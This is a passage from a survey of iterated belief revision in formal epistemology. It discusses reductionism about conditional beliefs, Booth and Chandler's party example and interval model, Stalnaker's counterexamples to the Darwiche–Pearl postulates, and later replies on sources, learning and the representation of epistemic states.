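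The paper's weaker principle, *equality of relative impact*, only requires each penalty to exceed the agent's previous disbelief in the news by the same constant c. The penalties in the example satisfy this principle with c = 1. Selection strategies of this kind respect splitting for plain news about a single subject. If κ splits, κ(A) and κ(not-A) depend only on the subject that A is about, so the penalty is the same whether the agent revises the whole state or just the part about that subject.

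For a new conditional A ⇒ B, the principle by design covers only worlds in which A is true. The guest's penalties of 2 and 1 both satisfy it with c = 1, but it does not determine whether a guest who has heard about the menu should find rain more plausible than before.

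## Do an agent's present conditional beliefs settle its future ones?

Natural, restrained and lexicographic revision each take a plausibility ordering and a sentence and return a new ordering. Because an ordering encodes all of an agent's conditional beliefs, two agents who use the same one of these operators and now have the same conditional beliefs will keep the same ones as long as they learn the same things. Booth and Chandler argue against this view in *The Irreducibility of Iterated to Single Revision* (2017). They call it reductionist because it reduces repeated revision to single revisions.

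### The case for reductionism

This view gives an answer for every sequence of news. Suppose that any two agents with the same ordering would agree after any two pieces of news. If two such agents both learn A, they will agree whatever they learn next, so they still have the same ordering. The same argument applies to each later piece of news. In a finite language, a finite table therefore covers every sequence, however long. With four possible worlds, there are 75 plausibility orderings and 15 different consistent pieces of news, so the table has 1,125 entries.

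Reductionism also accounts for nested conditionals, which describe what an agent would believe after two pieces of news. If the ordering determines those beliefs, the agent's simple conditional beliefs determine all its nested ones.

C1 to C4 already go most of the way. Booth and Chandler prove that, given the AGM postulates, they amount to a single rule for an agent that learns A and then B:

- If it ends up believing A, it has the beliefs it would have formed on learning "A and B".
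- If it ends up rejecting A, it has the beliefs it would have formed on learning B alone.
- If it ends up with no view about A, it has only the beliefs that these two outcomes share.

The only open question is whether the agent still believes A after learning B. The three operators use different tests for this, but each test depends only on the agent's responses to A, to B and to their combinations. This makes the operators reductionist in an even stronger sense, because none of the agent's other conditional beliefs can affect the result.

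### Sam and Pam

In a version of Booth and Chandler's main example, Vera and Hugo have both heard that Sam and Pam are invited to a party, and that the venue is so far out of town that neither guest is likely to go. Vera also believes that Sam and Pam don't get on and are unlikely to attend the same party. Hugo believes that they have never met.

Vera and Hugo have the same conditional beliefs about who will come. If they learned that Sam was coming, they would still expect Pam to stay at home, and if they learned that Pam was coming, they would still expect Sam to stay at home, because the venue would be just as far away. If they learned only that at least one of the two was coming, they could not say which. So both rank "neither comes" as most plausible, then "only Sam" and "only Pam" tied, then "both".

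Now they learn that Pam is coming, and later that Sam is coming. Hugo should expect both guests, since the news about Sam has nothing to do with Pam. Vera may reasonably conclude that Pam will have made other plans after all. But each of the three operators must give Hugo and Vera the same result. Natural and restrained revision lead both to expect only Sam, and lexicographic revision leads both to expect Sam and Pam.

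Booth and Chandler trace the difference to evidence. Vera and Hugo both accept "if Sam comes, Pam won't", but Vera regards Sam's coming as a reason for Pam to stay away, while Hugo thinks the distance will keep Pam away whatever Sam does. When Hugo learns that Pam is making the trip, he loses his only reason for doubting that she would come. A conditional belief settles what someone would conclude, but not which of their beliefs would be the reason. In *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, Pollock and Gillies object more broadly that theories consisting of postulates leave out the arguments that support an agent's beliefs.

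The appeal to evidence does not yet give us a rule. Chandler proposes that an agent takes B as a reason not to believe A exactly when it would not believe A after learning A and then B. On that definition, Vera and Hugo disagree about evidence because they would respond differently to the two pieces of news, so their disagreement about evidence can't also explain why they respond differently.

Booth and Chandler's second pair of cases is less convincing. This time the agent believes that the party has been cancelled, and has no other reason to think that Sam and Pam won't be there. It knows that the two avoid each other during rough patches, but not whether they are going through one now. On learning that Pam will be there, it concludes that the party is on and has no view about Sam. Booth and Chandler think that if it then learns that Sam will be there, it may reasonably suspend judgement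 about Pam. But the news about Sam is consistent with everything the agent believes by then, so Preservation, an AGM postulate, requires it to keep believing that Pam will be there. Anyone who finds the example persuasive has to give up that postulate, whatever they think of reductionism.

Ranking functions can distinguish Vera from Hugo, as they distinguished the two agents who heard about Tweety. If Vera ranks "both" far below the other possibilities and Hugo ranks it only a little below them, Darwiche and Pearl's operator leads Vera to expect only Sam and Hugo to expect both guests.

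A reductionist who wants to do without numbers can reply that the story relies on the belief that Sam and Pam dislike each other, which four worlds cannot represent. If we add a basic sentence for this, Vera and Hugo have different orderings, and the example no longer shows that agents with all the same conditional beliefs can diverge. But this reply does not help the three operators, because they depend only on the agent's responses to combinations of "Pam is coming" and "Sam is coming", and Vera and Hugo still agree about those.

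Booth and Chandler also reject the reply itself. They imagine an agent with only two basic sentences, one for each guest, and ask whether it would have to take Vera's attitude or Hugo's if only one of the two were rational. They add that it would be unattractive for orderings to suffice for agents with many concepts but not for agents with few. This argument is weaker than the original story, because an agent with only those two sentences could not represent any reason to think that Sam's coming counts against Pam's.

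### Worlds as intervals

Booth and Chandler's next paper, *On Strengthening the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, adds information to the ordering without using ranks. It builds on a model by Booth and Meyer in which every world has an interval instead of a single position. When news arrives, a world moves to the more plausible end of its interval if the news is true in it, and to the less plausible end if the news is false in it. The more plausible ends must come in the same order as the less plausible ends, so no interval lies inside another. This shared order is the agent's present plausibility ordering.

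When the agent learns A, every A-world takes the better end of its interval and every other world takes the worse end. If the best A-worlds are not yet at the top, a step of natural revision moves them there. The table gives intervals that suit Hugo and Vera, though only the order of the numbers matters.

| World | Hugo's interval | Hugo after "Pam is coming" | Vera's interval | Vera after "Pam is coming" |
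|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither comes | 0 to 3 | 3 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| only Pam | 2 to 5 | 2 | 2 to 3 | 2, then moved to the top |
| only Sam | 2 to 5 | 5 | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| both come | 4 to 7 | 4 | 4 to 5 | 4 |

Hugo and Vera start with the same conditional beliefs because the better ends of their intervals come in the same order. When they learn that Sam is coming too, Hugo expects both guests, because 4 is less than 5, and Vera expects only Sam, because 3 is less than 4. Vera's intervals overlap only where worlds are tied, which always yields restrained revision. If every interval overlapped with every other, the result would be lexicographic revision. Hugo's intervals overlap more than Vera's, but not every pair overlaps.

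Interval states also connect what an agent would believe after different pieces of news. Booth and Chandler show that one principle of this kind, that nothing prepares an agent to keep believing A better than learning A itself, is too strong. It says that if an agent that had just learned A would no longer believe A after learning B, then an agent that had just learned something else, C, should not believe A after learning B either. Let C be "A and B". An agent that learns "A and B" and then B still believes A. By the principle, an agent that learns A and then B must also believe A whenever A and B are consistent, and only lexicographic revision has this result.

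They also give a counterexample. We hear that a woman is a professional archer, and then that she missed a target five yards away, so we conclude that she is not a professional. If we had first heard that she was a professional archer who was not wearing her glasses, we would still have believed she was a professional after hearing about the miss. Interval states obey a weaker principle, which applies only if the agent, having learned C, believes that A and B are not both true. Someone who knows about the glasses does not believe this, because a professional without her glasses might well miss.

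The intervals determine only the next ordering. After the news about Pam, Hugo and Vera need new intervals before anyone can work out the ordering that would follow another piece of news, and the model requires only that these intervals fit the ordering they now have. Booth and Chandler leave open whether an epistemic state is just an assignment of intervals. Without the finite table, their model doesn't guarantee an answer for every sequence of revisions.

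### Stalnaker's witnesses

Stalnaker, in *Iterated Belief Revision* (2009), attacks the postulates that the three operators have in common. His example against C2 uses two fair coins, each in its own box. Alice reports that the first coin is heads, and Bert reports that the second is heads. Then Carla and Dora, who are more reliable than Alice and Bert, report that the first and second coins, respectively, are tails. Finally Elmer, the most reliable of all, reports that the first coin is heads.

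The witnesses are all independent, and Elmer has contradicted Carla but not Dora, so we should believe that the first coin is heads and the second is tails. But "the first coin is heads" contradicts "both coins are tails", so C2 requires us to discard everything we learned from Carla and Dora. We then go back to what Alice and Bert told us and believe that both coins are heads.

This case has the same form as that of the adder and the multiplier, except that the story itself has two sources. Stalnaker counts Carla's and Dora's reports as a single input because the agent comes to believe both at the same time. He grants that one could question this, but points out that the theory has no rule for what counts as a single input and no way to represent independent sources. As with the adder, Darwiche and Pearl's operator gives the right answer if the agent treats the reports as two inputs.

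Stalnaker's objection to C1 has a structure that he credits to Matthew Ginsberg, who had varied an example of Quine's. *Robert Stalnaker's Counter-Example to Rational Monotony* (Strasser and Antonelli 2024) retells a version about three composers. We believe that Verdi was Italian and that Bizet and Satie were French. Then we learn that Verdi and Bizet were compatriots, so we no longer know whether those two were French or Italian, but we still believe Satie was French. Next we learn that Verdi and Satie were compatriots, so all three came from the same country. Stalnaker thinks we should now suspend judgement about Satie as well.

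Preservation forbids this, because the last piece of news was consistent with our beliefs. We have to keep "Satie was French" and conclude that all three were. Someone who learns all at once that the three were compatriots must then reach the same conclusion, because under C1 it makes no difference whether they learned part of this beforehand. Stalnaker proves more generally that C1, together with the basic postulates, implies the two conjunction postulates. He therefore regards these as in effect principles about repeated revision, to be accepted or rejected along with C1.

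The right conclusion in this example depends on how we compare mistakes. If all three were French, we were wrong only about Verdi. If all three were Italian, we were wrong about both Bizet and Satie. Someone who counts mistakes should conclude that all three were French, as the postulates require. Someone who thinks one possibility is less plausible than another only if it involves all the same mistakes and more cannot rank these two possibilities, and will suspend judgement. A plausibility ordering does not allow incomparable possibilities.

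Booth and Chandler note that neither example refutes reductionism as such, because an operator on orderings need not satisfy C1 or C2. The examples do count against the three standard operators, which satisfy both.

### Did the story leave out the sources?

Pacuit, Pedersen and Romeijn (2013), in *When is an example a counterexample?*, reply that Stalnaker's example is incomplete. If we believe both coins are heads and then learn from a single report that both are tails, an ordering that obeys C2 ranks "both heads" above the two mixed cases. We have in effect come to believe that the coins are correlated. Whether that is reasonable depends on how the reports are connected, and the word "independent" does not settle this.

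They therefore add the reports to the model. The agent has probabilities for the coins and for what each witness would say, and conditions on having received each report. In one version, a report is false with a probability of about γ for Alice and Bert, γ² for Carla and Dora, and γ³ for Elmer, where γ is a very small number. In another, the reports that arrive together tend to stand or fall together, so that a second false report is less surprising once the first is false. The exponents of γ behave like ranks:

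| Coins (first, second) | Separate reports, before Elmer | After Elmer | Connected reports, before Elmer | After Elmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| heads, tails | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| tails, heads | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| tails, tails | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The agent ends up where Stalnaker wants it if the reports are separate. Connecting them leads it to believe that both coins are heads, as C2 requires. In a third version, Elmer almost always defers to Carla, unless he suspects something is wrong with the method she and Dora both used. His disagreement with Carla is then a reason to doubt Dora too, although he has said nothing about her coin. If γ is infinitely small, beliefs formed this way satisfy the AGM postulates.

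The reply shows that the story is open to more than one reading, but it does little to defend C2. Once the language records who said what, "Carla says tails" and "Elmer says heads" are compatible, so C2 does not apply to them and no longer constrains what the agent should believe about the coins. The extra detail also makes the model large, with 256 possible worlds for two coins and the reports about them.

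Pacuit and colleagues acknowledge that their account may not satisfy someone who wants a theory of how methods of revision themselves change, because their agent only conditions the same initial probabilities on a growing set of reports. They also acknowledge that we still need to know when we can safely ignore the sources. For probabilities, Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern found a condition under which conditioning on a message's content gives the same result as conditioning on having received the message. Pacuit and colleagues propose extending this condition to AGM revision.

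Stalnaker would not dispute much of this. He concludes that we can say little of substance about repeated revision if our theory cannot represent information about the agent's sources.

### What does it mean to learn something?

Friedman and Halpern's doubts about C2 are part of a wider criticism of judging postulates by short intuitive justifications. They think a theory must first specify what an epistemic state is, what an agent can observe, whether the agent knows its observations to be true or merely believes them, and how it revises its beliefs.

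Lehmann, for example, proposed in 1995 that learning something one already believes should not affect one's later beliefs. Friedman and Halpern test this with an agent whose ranks are those of state R, so that it is surer of "bird" than of "red". If it learns that the animal is not a red bird, it concludes that the animal is a bird of another colour. But suppose it first looks again and sees that the animal is red, as it already believed. If observing something means coming to know it, "red" is now beyond doubt. When the agent then learns that the animal is not a red bird, it must conclude that the animal is red but not a bird. Lehmann's postulate therefore fails on this reading of "learning", though it holds for natural revision.

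Whether even the Success postulate holds depends on what it means to learn A. Friedman and Halpern imagine a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones, drops a heavy textbook and a very light novel from the tower of Pisa, and sees them land together. One such experiment would probably not change the scientist's mind. If learning A means accepting A, Success is trivial, but it is then hard to say when an agent has learned something. If it means observing A, the agent has to weigh the observation against its existing beliefs and may not come to believe A.

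Reductionism is much easier to defend on the reading where agents know what they observe. Friedman and Halpern show that this reading supports an extra postulate, that learning A and then B leads to the same beliefs as learning "A and B" whenever A and B are consistent. Since no observation can contradict an earlier one, every sequence of observations then amounts to a single revision of the agent's original state, so the agent's original conditional beliefs settle all its later beliefs, including conditional ones.

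On this reading Vera is wrong. If she knows that Pam is coming and then learns that Sam is, she has to believe that both are coming, however much they dislike each other. Her answer makes sense only if the news about Pam could be mistaken or out of date. In that case, a defender of reductionism will say she learned only that someone had told her Pam was coming. Booth and Chandler's example therefore counts against operators that take "Pam is coming" as their input. It counts less against reductionism for agents that can represent every message and its source, but few agents have conditional beliefs about every message they might receive.

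Friedman and Halpern assume that what an agent takes itself to know cannot be revised. Stalnaker thinks that this concept of knowledge, though common in computer science, distorts the issues. For him, taking oneself to know something means being in a state that guides action the way knowledge does, and a person can be in such a state and later find out they were wrong. Contradictory reports then become possible again, along with the problem of what to do about them.

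Another possibility is to keep the ordering simple and let the revision rule depend on how much the agent trusts the source. Pacuit (2012), in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, has an agent delete all the worlds that an infallible source rules out, use natural revision for a trusted source, and use lexicographic revision for a strongly trusted one. Later news can then overturn a report from a merely trusted source more easily than one from a strongly trusted source. This explains why one agent may revise differently on different occasions, but not why Vera and Hugo could revise differently after hearing the same news from a person they trust equally.

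### What does an epistemic state contain?

Rott departs furthest from reductionism. He proposes to represent a belief state as a function that takes a sequence of inputs and returns the beliefs the agent would have after them. Such states can be sensitive to the history of earlier changes, and the definition allows Vera and Hugo to have different ones. The drawback is that a state of this kind only lists the agent's responses, without restricting how its response to three pieces of news should relate to its response to two. Additional postulates have to supply all such restrictions.

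In *On the Representation of Darwiche and Pearl's Epistemic States for Iterated Belief Revision* (2022), Nicolas Schwind, Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez looked for a standard form between these extremes. They found that plausibility orderings cannot represent all the states that Darwiche and Pearl's framework allows, and that some operators need more states than there are whole numbers. For example, suppose each agent follows an endless plan for when to use restrained revision and when to use lexicographic revision. There are as many such plans as infinite strings of zeros and ones, which is more than there are whole numbers. With finitely many worlds, there are only as many ranking functions as whole numbers, so there are too few to give each plan its own.

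Schwind and colleagues showed, however, that ranking functions are enough under a mild assumption about the set of states. Every ordering with at least two levels corresponds to infinitely many ranking functions, which differ in the sizes of the gaps between levels, so the gaps can encode whatever else distinguishes one state from another. Gaps used this way need not measure how firmly the agent believes anything.
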